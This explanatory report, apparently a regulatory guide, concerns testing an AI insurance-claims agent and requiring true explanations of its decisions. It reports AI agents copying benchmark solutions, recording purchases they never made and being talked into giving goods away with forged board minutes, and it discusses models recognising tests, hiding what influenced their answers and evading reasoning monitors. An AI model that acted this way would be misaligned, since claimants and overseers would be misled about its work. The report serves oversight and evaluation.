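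The formula is less convincing than the evidence behind it. Caban presents it as a conceptual model, not a theorem, and it assumes that the stages fail independently. He can't calculate the total for any of the five benchmark set-ups he examines, because nobody has a usable measure of the grading stage. For τ-bench's retail tasks, he uses the 38% from the airline tasks in his estimate. Errors can also cancel out, as when a harsh grader offsets easy tasks. A regulator would do better to ask for evidence on each stage than to multiply three uncertain numbers.

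For the claims agent, experienced handlers could check a random sample of the test claims and of the grader's marks. The insurer should then compare the scores with other evidence. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that scores on tests of the same ability should be more closely related to each other than to scores on tests of other abilities. The most useful comparison is with the agent's work on real claims, although the insurer has to wait until it has those results. If versions of the agent that score higher on the test don't make fewer mistakes on real claims, the test is measuring something other than how accurately the agent handles them.

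### Tests that wear out

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies used from August 2024 to show how well their models repair software. OpenAI created it by having engineers filter an older, less reliable set. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

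One reason was contamination, meaning that models had seen test material in training. The problems come from public software projects, and many AI developers train their models on that code. Every leading model that OpenAI checked could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for at least some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identifier. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the model's chain of thought included a detail from the software's release notes that the hidden tests required but the problem description omitted.

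The other reason was faulty grading. OpenAI audited 138 problems that an earlier model had not solved consistently, with at least six engineers reviewing each one, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. For instance, some tests accepted only a function with a particular name that the problem never mentioned. These flaws had been there from the start, but they mattered more as models solved nearly all the other problems.

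About 82 of the problems, or 16% of the set, are flawed. If models could solve these only by having memorized the answers, the highest possible score without memorization would be about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, so any further gain could easily have come from memorization.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, and the best models' scores on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. If only 70% of the tasks were sound, a model that passed 80% must have passed at least about a third of the broken ones. This is quite possible, because some had tests loose enough to accept an incomplete repair. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*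 reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

A test can become less reliable even if nobody sees the answers. Bean and colleagues point out that developers acting in good faith gradually select methods that suit a popular benchmark. Suppose a provider tries ten versions of its agent on the same 500 test claims, and each version has a true error rate of 2%. If their mistakes are independent, the best version will on average make five or six errors, a measured rate of about 1.1%. The provider could then report, without any dishonesty, an error rate just over half the true one.

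The remedy is to keep the test set private, renew it often and limit the number of attempts. Insurers are well placed to do this because 10,000 new claims arrive every week, and no model has seen them in training. If an agent runs on the provider's computers, the provider may receive every test claim. Unless a contract stops the provider from keeping those claims, the tester should use each set only once.

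Keeping a test set secret doesn't correct errors in its answer key and may keep people from finding them. OpenAI's engineers found the flaws in SWE-bench Verified because they could read the problems and the tests. A tester could get most of the benefits of both secrecy and openness by publishing each test set after retiring it, with the claimants' personal details removed.

### Tests under easier conditions

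Fresh, well-marked test cases are still a poor guide if the agent will work under different conditions, such as with customers who behave differently. After the agent in Anthropic's vending-machine trials lost money on its first shop, Anthropic gave it newer models, a record of what each item had cost, and a procedure for checking prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks with a loss became rare. But *Project Vend* (2025) mentions that staff had begun to tire of pressing the agent for discounts, so some of the improvement may have come from customers bargaining less.

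Anthropic then let journalists at the Wall Street Journal try both the old and new versions. Joanna Stern, who ran the machine there, writes in an article republished by To Vima that the old version followed its rules until the newspaper opened the chat to nearly 70 journalists. One of them spent more than 140 messages persuading the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine, and another invented a company rule that required it to stop charging. The agent cut all its prices to zero, gave away a PlayStation and ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

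The new version had a second AI agent as its chief executive, and for a while it refused to cut prices. A reporter then produced forged board minutes that suspended all for-profit sales. Both agents accepted them, and everything was free again. Gardhouse and colleagues attribute the $1,000 loss to the new version, but Stern's account places it before the upgrade. The contrast between the two offices holds under either account.

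A newer agent resisted this kind of trick but made mistakes when it was busy. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes a trial in which about 25 journalists at Fortune asked the agent to buy supplies for a conference. Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the earlier trials, had built it. The agent rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper, but when it faced dozens of requests at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't. Tests of the claims agent should therefore include forged documents, persistent claimants and the rush of claims that follows a storm.

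These were informal trials with small sums at stake. In a larger case, independent researchers checked a developer's figures in hospitals. Epic, an American supplier of medical records software, built a model to warn staff that a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Researchers often judge such models by AUROC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

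Epic reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83 from studies at three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three outside studies with a combined cohort of 922,754 and found 0.65. Results varied widely between hospitals, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for the outside checks. Epic's figures may therefore have been accurate for its three sites but wrong for many others.

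Epic later produced a second version, which did much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covered 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems and found an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92. Performance still differed considerably between institutions, and only a small share of the many alerts staff received were correct. The researchers advise each institution to check the model on its own patients.

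Local checks matter even when a model's ability to tell cases apart stays the same. Suppose a provider truthfully tells two insurers that the claims agent spots 80% of fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones. If 1% of the first insurer's 10,000 claims are fraudulent, the agent will flag 80 fraudulent claims and 990 honest ones, so only about 7% of the flagged claims will be fraudulent. If 5% of the second insurer's claims are fraudulent, the share will be about 30%.

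An insurer can test how well an agent handles the insurer's own claims by running it alongside the staff. The agent decides every incoming claim but makes no payments, while handlers settle the claims as usual without seeing its decisions. In Lichtenberg's article, Lukas Petersson, the head of Andon Labs, similarly advises large companies to let an AI run a copy of the business in parallel and see where it fails.

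A parallel trial also reduces the work needed to compare the agent with the staff. Three weeks would cover 30,000 claims. Suppose the agent and the staff reach the same result on 95% of them. They are both right or both wrong on those claims, so any difference in their error rates must come from the other 1,500. Reviewing those 1,500 at 15 minutes each would take 375 hours, compared with 7,500 hours for the whole set. Reviewers would still need to examine some of the agreed claims, because the agent and the staff may make the same mistake, including a severe one.

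A parallel trial can't show how claimants would interact with the agent, because they are still dealing with people. If the agent would have asked for a different document, no claimant sends it, and nobody spends 140 messages trying to wear the agent down. A trial like this would have revealed little about how readily the vending machine gave things away. To see how its agent responds to such pressure, the insurer needs testers who try to cheat it, or a limited period of real use.

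### Systems that behave differently under test

A maker can also design a product to do well only when someone is testing it. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the emissions controls in full during a test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States.

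In 2014, engineers at West Virginia University put measuring equipment in diesel cars, drove them on ordinary roads, and found that they emitted more than they had in laboratory tests. Another laboratory test would probably have shown low emissions again. The European Union has since added a road test to its approval procedure for new cars.

A language model can mislead a test without anyone intending it. Researchers have found that these models can often tell a test from real use. Invented names or an implausibly tidy file may be enough to reveal the test. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently in it, but a regulator can no longer assume that good behaviour in the test will continue afterwards. Penalties for fraud, like those Volkswagen eventually faced, are also a weak deterrent when the provider didn't plan the behaviour and may not know about it.

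An agent can also get a good score by cheating. The Decoder reported that models did this on SWE-Bench Pro by copying solutions. The claims agent might similarly record an identity check that it never made. Testers who investigate only the failures would miss this, so they should also read the action logs for a sample of the passes.

Making test claims more realistic helps, but the insurer can't be sure it has removed every clue that they are tests. It can avoid this problem by measuring the agent on live claims. If staff wait until the agent has settled the claims and then pick some at random to rework, there is no separate test for the agent to recognise or the provider to prepare for.

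### Why measurement is still worthwhile

The failures described here came to light largely because someone measured again under other conditions or checked the test itself, so they are a poor reason to replace performance standards with expert judgement. Expert judgement would have been no safer, since OpenAI had three engineers review each candidate problem for SWE-bench Verified and many flaws still got through. A stronger objection to performance standards is that correction can be slow. Volkswagen sold the affected cars in the United States for about six years, starting with the 2009 model year, before the authorities acted.

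Private tests, parallel trials and live checks cover different weaknesses, which is a good reason to use them together.

| Remedy | What it mends | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Private test set, renewed often | Memorised answers and tuning to known cases | A wrong answer key, unrealistic conditions and recognition of the test |
| Trial beside staff | Test claims that don't resemble the insurer's own | Claimants' reactions to the agent, and mistakes that staff share |
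| Repeated measurement on live cases | Differences between test and use, including recognition of tests | Harm already done, and faults that a single file doesn't reveal |

Private tests, parallel trials and live measurement all depend on reviewers who can tell a right settlement from a wrong one, so none makes up for a poor definition of success. The order matters because private tests and parallel trials can keep a bad agent from reaching customers, whereas live measurement finds mistakes only after they have harmed someone. But live measurement continues while the agent is in use, so it can also detect drift.

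If the insurer reworks 500 claims a week, it will have 2,000 results after four weeks. If 40 of those settlements are wrong, the estimated error rate is 2%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.4% to 2.7%. That is precise enough to show that an agent with a 1% error rate in testing is doing worse in real use, but the sample is far too small to estimate the rate of severe errors. A regulator could require the insurer to report the live error rate next to the test score and to explain any gap too large to be due to chance.

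## Deciding what explanation to require and checking that it is true

An error rate shows how often the claims agent goes wrong, but a claimant needs to know why it refused her claim. To contest the refusal, she needs the facts that counted against her and some idea of what evidence would change the result. The insurer's staff may have only minutes to decide whether to stop a payment or switch the agent off. An investigator looking into a run of bad refusals needs to know what caused them.

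Reed and colleagues say the regulator needs explanations at two points. Before the agent goes into use, the regulator has to understand how it might act to judge whether the insurer has guarded against the risks. After a failure, the regulator needs to know why it happened to judge whether the insurer's remedy will prevent another. An explanation can improve decisions only by luck if it is false, and may not improve them even if it is true.

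### Five explanations of one refusal

Suppose the agent refuses a £3,200 claim for a kitchen floor ruined by a leaking pipe. Its stated reason is that the leak was gradual and the policy covers only sudden leaks. The file contains photographs, a plumber's report, and a two-year-old note in which a handler called the claimant "difficult". When the insurer reruns the claim 100 times, the agent refuses it 95 times.

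| Kind of explanation | For the refused claim | Who can use it best |
|---|---|---|
| A model simple enough to read | A written rule refuses any leak that began more than 14 days before the claim, and this one began 60 days before | Everyone |
| Scores showing which inputs mattered | Refusals fall from 95 to 40 without the plumber's report and to 55 without the old note, and stay at 95 without the photographs | The investigator and the regulator |
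| A change that would have altered the outcome | The agent would have paid if the plumber had dated the leak to the past fortnight | The claimant |
| The agent's own account | Corrosion visible in the photographs shows that the leak was gradual | Staff, as a lead to follow up |
| A record of actions | The agent opened the claim form, the plumber's report and the old note, did not open the photographs, and sent the refusal at 14:04 | Staff, the investigator and the regulator |

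A readable rule is a faithful explanation of a decision because it determines that decision. Nobody can read a language model this way, but the agent could extract the date of the leak and the insurer could then apply a written rule to that date. The rule would explain the refusal, but not how the agent arrived at the date. Written rules also work badly for claims that nobody foresaw when writing them.

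The input scores show that the old note mattered a great deal, which the refusal letter left out. But these scores can mislead when documents overlap. If the claimant had repeated the plumber's findings on her form, removing either document would leave the agent with the same information, so both would appear unimportant. An investigator should therefore remove documents in combination as well as one at a time.

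The statement about the plumber's date is the most useful to the claimant, who can ask the plumber whether the date is right. Staff can also check the statement easily by changing the date, rerunning the claim, and counting how often the agent now pays. But a true statement may be incomplete. The agent would also have paid much more often without the old note, and an insurer that can choose which change to report has a strong reason to choose the plumber's date.

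The agent's own account costs almost nothing to produce, and in this case it is false. The agent cited photographs that it never opened.

### What the law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, express her view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

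The Court of Justice of the European Union explained that phrase in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the judgment, reproduced on BAILII, Dun & Bradstreet later gave CK information showing that her credit standing was very good, although the assessment had rated her uncreditworthy.

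The Court held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. According to the CJEU's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), one appropriate approach could be to tell the person how far different data about her would have led to a different result. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed material to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

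The Austrian court's expert had wanted CK to receive the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, so that she could check what the company told her. The information needed to check an explanation is often too complicated to serve as the explanation itself. A regulator can address this by requiring companies to give the claimant a short explanation and give the regulator the material needed to check it.

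The EU's AI Act requires different information for the deployer's staff and for the person affected by a decision. Under Article 13, the provider of a high-risk system must make it transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must describe, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that explains its output. Article 86 lets the affected person ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

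Article 86 applies only if the decision rests on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III (other than those for critical infrastructure) and has legal or similarly significant effects. The person must also believe that the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, and other EU law must not already give her the same right to an explanation. The claimant with the ruined floor probably couldn't use Article 86, because the insurance entry in Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, not household claims. An EU claimant in her position would have to rely on the GDPR.

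In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B give people who are refused credit a right to know the specific principal reasons. A lender can't just say the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or meet its internal standards. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, even if the applicant wouldn't see how those factors relate to creditworthiness. The commentary also says that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. These rules don't cover insurance claims, but an insurance regulator could borrow them. Their main drawback is that a reason such as "insufficient income" doesn't tell the applicant how much income would have been enough.

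The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises Canadian banks and insurers, gives firms more discretion. Under *Guideline E-23* on managing model risk, which takes effect on 1 May 2027, OSFI expects firms to set explainability requirements when they develop a model. These may vary with the model's purpose, autonomy and possible effect on customers. Reviewers independent of the developers confirm that the model's outputs are explainable enough for the intended use, and the firm revisits the requirements at deployment. OSFI added much of this after firms asked for more guidance on explainability. The guideline gives claimants no right to an explanation, and it doesn't specify how reviewers should establish that an explanation is true.

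The European ruling and Regulation B both require the reasons that actually operated, but neither prescribes a test for finding out what those were.

### Testing whether stated reasons are true

Researchers usually test a chain of thought by planting a hint. They ask a model a question, then ask it again with an added hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to that answer, the hint is the likely cause, so a faithful chain of thought should acknowledge it. *CRoS* (2026) uses hints that point to wrong answers, on questions the model gets right without them, and calculates:

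share acknowledged = switches in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence ÷ all switches to the hinted answer

To test the claims agent, a tester could take 1,000 valid claims that it pays and add a note calling the claimant difficult. Suppose agent A now refuses 200 of them, and its reasoning acknowledges the note in 120 cases, or 60%. Agent B refuses only 20 and acknowledges the note in 4, or 20%. Agent A is more candid, but the note has a hidden influence on 80 of its decisions, compared with 16 of agent B's. A regulator therefore needs a second figure:

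hidden influence = share of decisions that follow the hint × (1 − share acknowledged)

This gives 8% for agent A and 1.6% for agent B. The second figure also avoids the uncertainty in agent B's 20% acknowledgement rate. That rate is based on only 20 switches, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 6% and 44%.

An agent may give different answers on identical runs, so the tester should run the same claims again without the note and subtract the switches that still occur from the number seen with it.

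### What the tests have found

Anthropic ran the best-known version of this experiment in 2025, with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases.

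Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions. The share of influences acknowledged ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted the result better than its size did. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only about 28.6% of the final answers. Some of that gap may exist because answers are shorter. But a claimant usually receives only the final answer, so she may never see an influence that the agent's reasoning mentioned.

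Faithfulness figures depend heavily on the scoring method, so the higher figures in 2026 don't prove that models have become more candid. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three scoring methods to the same 10,276 switched answers. A search for set phrases rated 74.4% of them faithful. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the cases the search missed raised the figure to 82.6%, while a single judge, Claude Sonnet 4, rated 69.7% faithful.

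The methods disagreed most about hints that invited the model to defer to somebody's opinion. The search and panel together rated 97.3% of those cases faithful, while Claude rated only 53.9% faithful. The search checked only whether the reasoning mentioned the hint, whereas Claude had to judge whether the reasoning treated it as a reason for the answer. The model Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under one method and seventh under another. A rule that required "90% faithfulness" without fixing the scoring method would let providers choose the method that gave them the best score.

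Multiple-choice questions are also very different from insurance claims. The closest evidence for an agent that reads files comes from Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with signs of the user's own views. Every model received these signs sometimes in the user's message and sometimes, in the same words, as the result of a tool call. In some versions a summary stated the user's preference, while in others the model had to infer it from emails, notes or browsing history.

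Every model was less likely to record its decision to follow the preference when the information came through a tool or when it had to infer the preference. Hidden influence was between 3 and 21 percentage points higher for tool results than for user messages. The claims agent works largely under these conditions, because a handler's note would reach it through a database search and might only imply that the claimant was unwelcome. A hint test that put every hint in the claimant's own message would probably overstate how often the agent discloses what influenced it.

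A regulator can't get faithful explanations just by requiring firms to ask their agents for them. Gema and colleagues instructed agents to name their sources and state how each one affected the answer. The instruction narrowed the gap in hidden influence between tool results and user messages on seven models and widened it on four. On four of the seven, the gap narrowed mostly because hidden influence from user messages increased.

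### Chain of thought as evidence

Barez and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025), argue that a model's written reasoning should count as an explanation only if there is separate evidence that it is faithful. A language model processes information along many paths at once, but its written reasoning presents a single sequence of steps, so the text can be convincing and still omit much of what influenced the answer. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) goes further and argues that the chain of thought is only a verbal product of the model's reasoning, and was never really the reasoning itself.

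Another kind of test gives this view some support. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) describes removing one sentence of a model's reasoning at a time to see whether the answer changes. For general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary. The tasks were classifying the sentiment of short texts and solving school-level maths problems. Such models may well manage these without written reasoning, so harder tasks could give a different result.

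DeepSeek-R1 did much better on this test, although it acknowledged only 39% of Anthropic's hints. Both results are possible because a model can rely on the steps it writes down and still omit something else that influenced it.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) agrees that written reasoning is incomplete but considers it valuable to people who oversee AI systems. On difficult tasks, a model has to work through intermediate steps in writing, and those steps may reveal an intention to misbehave. The paper calls this opportunity for oversight fragile because changes in how developers train or design models could remove it.

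Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested this idea on eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They used simple hints that gave the answer away and complex ones that the model had to decode, for instance with arithmetic. Every model followed simple hints more often than chance would explain, and much of this went unacknowledged. Unacknowledged following exceeded the chance rate by 3 percentage points in the best cases and by 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, unacknowledged following fell close to the chance rate for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of the complex hints, but it nearly always disclosed this.

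The experiment can't show whether models were unable to decode the complex hints without writing out their reasoning or became less willing to follow them after reasoning openly. How much a model can do without written reasoning also varies. Most of the eleven models needed it to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 hardly did. If future models can do more without writing it down, their written reasoning may reveal less.

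A regulator can therefore rely more on chain of thought to detect misconduct that requires more thinking. Refusing a claim because of a name or an old note requires almost none, so the agent may never mention that reason. Diverting payments to an invented claimant without triggering the insurer's controls would take many steps, and the agent would be more likely to write some of them down. A chain of thought with no sign of discrimination is thus very weak evidence that the agent didn't discriminate.

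Even overseers may gain less than they expect from reading a model's reasoning. Gema and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Luna look for answers that a model had tailored to the user's views. Given the conversation, the answer and the reasoning, it achieved an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.73. The reasoning contributed at most 0.02 of that, and had no detectable benefit when the model had received the user's views through a tool. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, gained slightly more from the reasoning, including in the tool cases.

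Regulators can also make an agent's reasoning less useful as evidence if they penalise what they find in it. Dhoot and colleagues cite 2025 research showing that training a model to satisfy a monitor of its reasoning could make the reasoning obscure while the bad behaviour continued. If a regulator fined insurers whenever an agent's reasoning looked suspicious, providers would have an incentive to train models to write reasoning that raised no suspicion. It is safer to penalise wrongful refusals and use suspicious reasoning as a reason to investigate.

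### When a record of actions is enough

A record of actions lists which documents the agent opened, which tools it used, what it sent and when. It can show that the agent refused the leak claim without opening the photographs, but not why it didn't open them or how much weight it gave the old note.

For many purposes, a record of what happened is enough. If the insurer's rules forbid payment to an unverified account, the record shows whether the agent verified the account, and its reasons for skipping the check don't affect whether it broke the rule. A claimant who should have received £3,200 is owed the money whatever caused the refusal. The record can also show that some faults arose outside the agent, such as a database returning another customer's policy.

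The record is not enough when the reason for a decision is what makes it unlawful. A refusal based on ethnicity and a refusal based on a plumber's report may leave identical records, with the same documents opened in the same order. An investigator has to rerun the claim under a different name to tell them apart. The reason also matters when the insurer wants to prevent a repeat. Reed and colleagues warn that one breach by an agent is little guide to whether that agent or a similar one will act the same way again.

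To make such reruns possible, the insurer needs to keep the documents as they stood at the time, the agent's instructions, a record of the model's version and settings, and the results each tool returned. It also needs continued access to that version of the model, which the provider may withdraw. A contract could require the provider to keep old versions available for as long as claimants can bring a complaint.

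Software outside the agent should record what the agent does, since the agent's own log may be no more reliable than its other accounts of its actions. OSFI's *Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) warned Canadian financial firms that AI-initiated activity can be hard to trace and that shared login credentials obscure who did what. The bulletin suggests giving each agent its own identity, then logging and reviewing its activity and tool use. Staff can use the same logs to monitor the agent as it works.

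### Wording for a tested explanation

A regulator could require the explanation given to a claimant to identify a change that would have altered the decision, because the insurer can check that without understanding the model's internal workings. The check can also show that a refusal depended partly on chance. If the agent refuses the unchanged claim in only six runs out of ten, a person should decide it instead.

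The hint test needs a limit on how often a hint can change the agent's decision without the agent acknowledging it. To be 95% confident that a given kind of hint does this in fewer than 1% of decisions, the regulator needs to see no such changes in about 300 test claims. Reviewers need to read only the claims on which the decision changed. For characteristics such as ethnicity, the limit should cover acknowledged changes too, because admitting to discrimination doesn't make it lawful.

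The rule for insurers might read:

1. When an AI system refuses or reduces a claim, the insurer must tell the claimant in plain language which facts and policy terms the decision depended on. It must also describe at least one realistic change in those facts that would have led to a better result for the claimant.
2. Before sending the explanation, the insurer must rerun the claim ten times unchanged and ten times with the stated change. If the original decision recurs in fewer than nine of the unchanged runs, or the better result occurs in fewer than nine of the changed runs, a person must decide the claim and give the reasons.
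3. The insurer must not present the AI system's own account of its reasoning as the reason for a decision unless reruns of the claim support that account.
4. Before the system enters use, and after any change to its model, instructions or tools that could affect its decisions, an independent tester must add information that should not affect the outcome to at least 300 representative claims for each kind of information tested. The tester must place some of it in documents that the system retrieves for itself.
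5. The tester must report how many decisions changed with and without the added information, how many of the changes the system's reasoning acknowledged, and the exact scoring method. The system fails if any change attributable to the added information goes unacknowledged, or if a legally protected characteristic changes any decision.
6. Software outside the AI system must record the documents it opens, the tools it uses and the actions it takes. The insurer must keep this record, and everything needed to rerun the claim, until the period for complaints has ended.
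7. An insurer or provider that considers any of this material a trade secret must give it to the regulator, which will decide what the claimant may see.

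## Testing whether explanations help the people who receive them

Rerunning a claim can show that an explanation is true, but after reading it a handler may still approve a wrong refusal and a claimant may still drop a good case. Only experiments with people can show whether explanations help. In most of these experiments, people make decisions with advice from an AI system, and researchers compare those who see its explanations with those who see only its recommendations.

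### Trust, acceptance and rejection

Studies often merge three outcomes. Trust is how much confidence people say they have in the system. Correct acceptance is the share of right recommendations that people follow. Correct rejection is the share of wrong recommendations that they overrule. When there are only two options, the accuracy of the final decisions depends on both acceptance and rejection:

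accuracy = a × correct acceptance + (1 − a) × correct rejection

If a high share of a system's recommendations are right, anything that makes people agree with it more often will tend to make their decisions more accurate, even if they get worse at spotting its mistakes.

Suppose the insurer holds 1,000 difficult decisions for a handler's approval, and the claims agent is right about 900 of them. The handlers' results might look like this:

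| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust, out of 5 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| Right decisions accepted | 810 of 900 (90%) | 864 of 900 (96%) |
| Wrong decisions rejected | 50 of 100 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| Final decisions that are right | 860 (86%) | 894 (89.4%) |

With the explanations, the handlers miss 70 of the agent's mistakes, up from 50, but make 54 fewer needless reversals. The explanations are therefore worth having only if a missed mistake costs less than 2.7 times as much as a needless reversal, which is unlikely for severe errors. An insurer that measured only trust or accuracy would still conclude that the explanations worked. The handlers also do slightly worse in both columns than the agent, which was right about 90% of these decisions.

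Few researchers measure performance, decisions and attitudes such as trust together. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a review of research on AI advice to clinicians, found only five studies that covered all three. Measuring trust is a poor substitute for measuring the other two. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants reported less trust in wrong recommendations than in right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones.

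### Early experiments

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that, in earlier studies that found explanations helpful, the AI system alone was more accurate than the person and the system together. Removing the person would have improved accuracy further. They therefore chose tasks on which people and the system were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether reviews of beer and books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. About 100 people took part in each condition.

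On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, and the system was right 84% of the time. People who saw the system's recommendation and its confidence were right 89% of the time. Those who also saw an explanation of the recommended answer were right 88% of the time, and no kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy on any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could see the system's mistakes for themselves.

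A 2023 trial in the medical journal JAMA tested whether explanations would expose a deliberately biased model. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients who had respiratory failure, using case descriptions and X-rays. Without AI, they were about 73% accurate. A reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 points with them.

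The biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. One of them predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, and the heat map explaining its predictions highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. In the trial, which used written cases, the explanations did not help clinicians recover the lost accuracy. Heat maps are hard to interpret, so a plain warning that the model was relying on the patient's age might have worked better. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports a similar result for 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. They scored 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with both predictions and heat maps, but the last increase was not statistically significant.

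*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Explanations made no significant difference.

The relative ability of the person and the system mattered much more. When people were better than the system, the two together beat either alone, but when the system was better, adding a person made the results worse than the system achieved alone. One group ran the same experiment on different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the system 73% and the two together 69%. On pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the system 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task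 are also good at judging when to overrule the system. An insurer would therefore gain most by sending its handlers the kinds of claims they settle better than the agent does.

### Experiments with language models

People may find a language model's prose explanations easier to use than a heat map. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw predictions from GPT-4o, and three-quarters of them also saw explanations in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. None of the styles significantly changed participants' accuracy. People followed the predictions more often when they saw neutral explanations than when they saw none. An exploratory analysis suggested that explanations increased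 reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), Mishra, Holstein and colleagues asked 240 people whether used cars were overpriced and gave them advice from GPT-5.1 that was right 75% of the time. Explanations raised the rate at which people accepted correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People rejected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

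Some participants also saw the model's separate verdicts from the photographs and from the car's specifications. This made them more likely to accept correct advice (74.7%, compared with 69.8%) but less likely to reject wrong advice (35.8%, compared with 41.9%). The researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement between the two verdicts did not indicate whether the advice was right, but people still treated it as confirmation. Each group made the right decision only 62% to 67% of the time and would have done better by following the advice every time.

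The best result for explanations comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which used LSAT questions and advice from ChatGPT-5 that was right 60% of the time. The model's explanations raised the share of correct recommendations that people accepted from 62.5% to 89.2%, and the share of wrong ones that they replaced with the right answer from 27.5% to 47.5%. People's accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%, compared with the model's 60%. However, each group had only 20 people, and those who read explanations by human experts reached only 55.5% accuracy.

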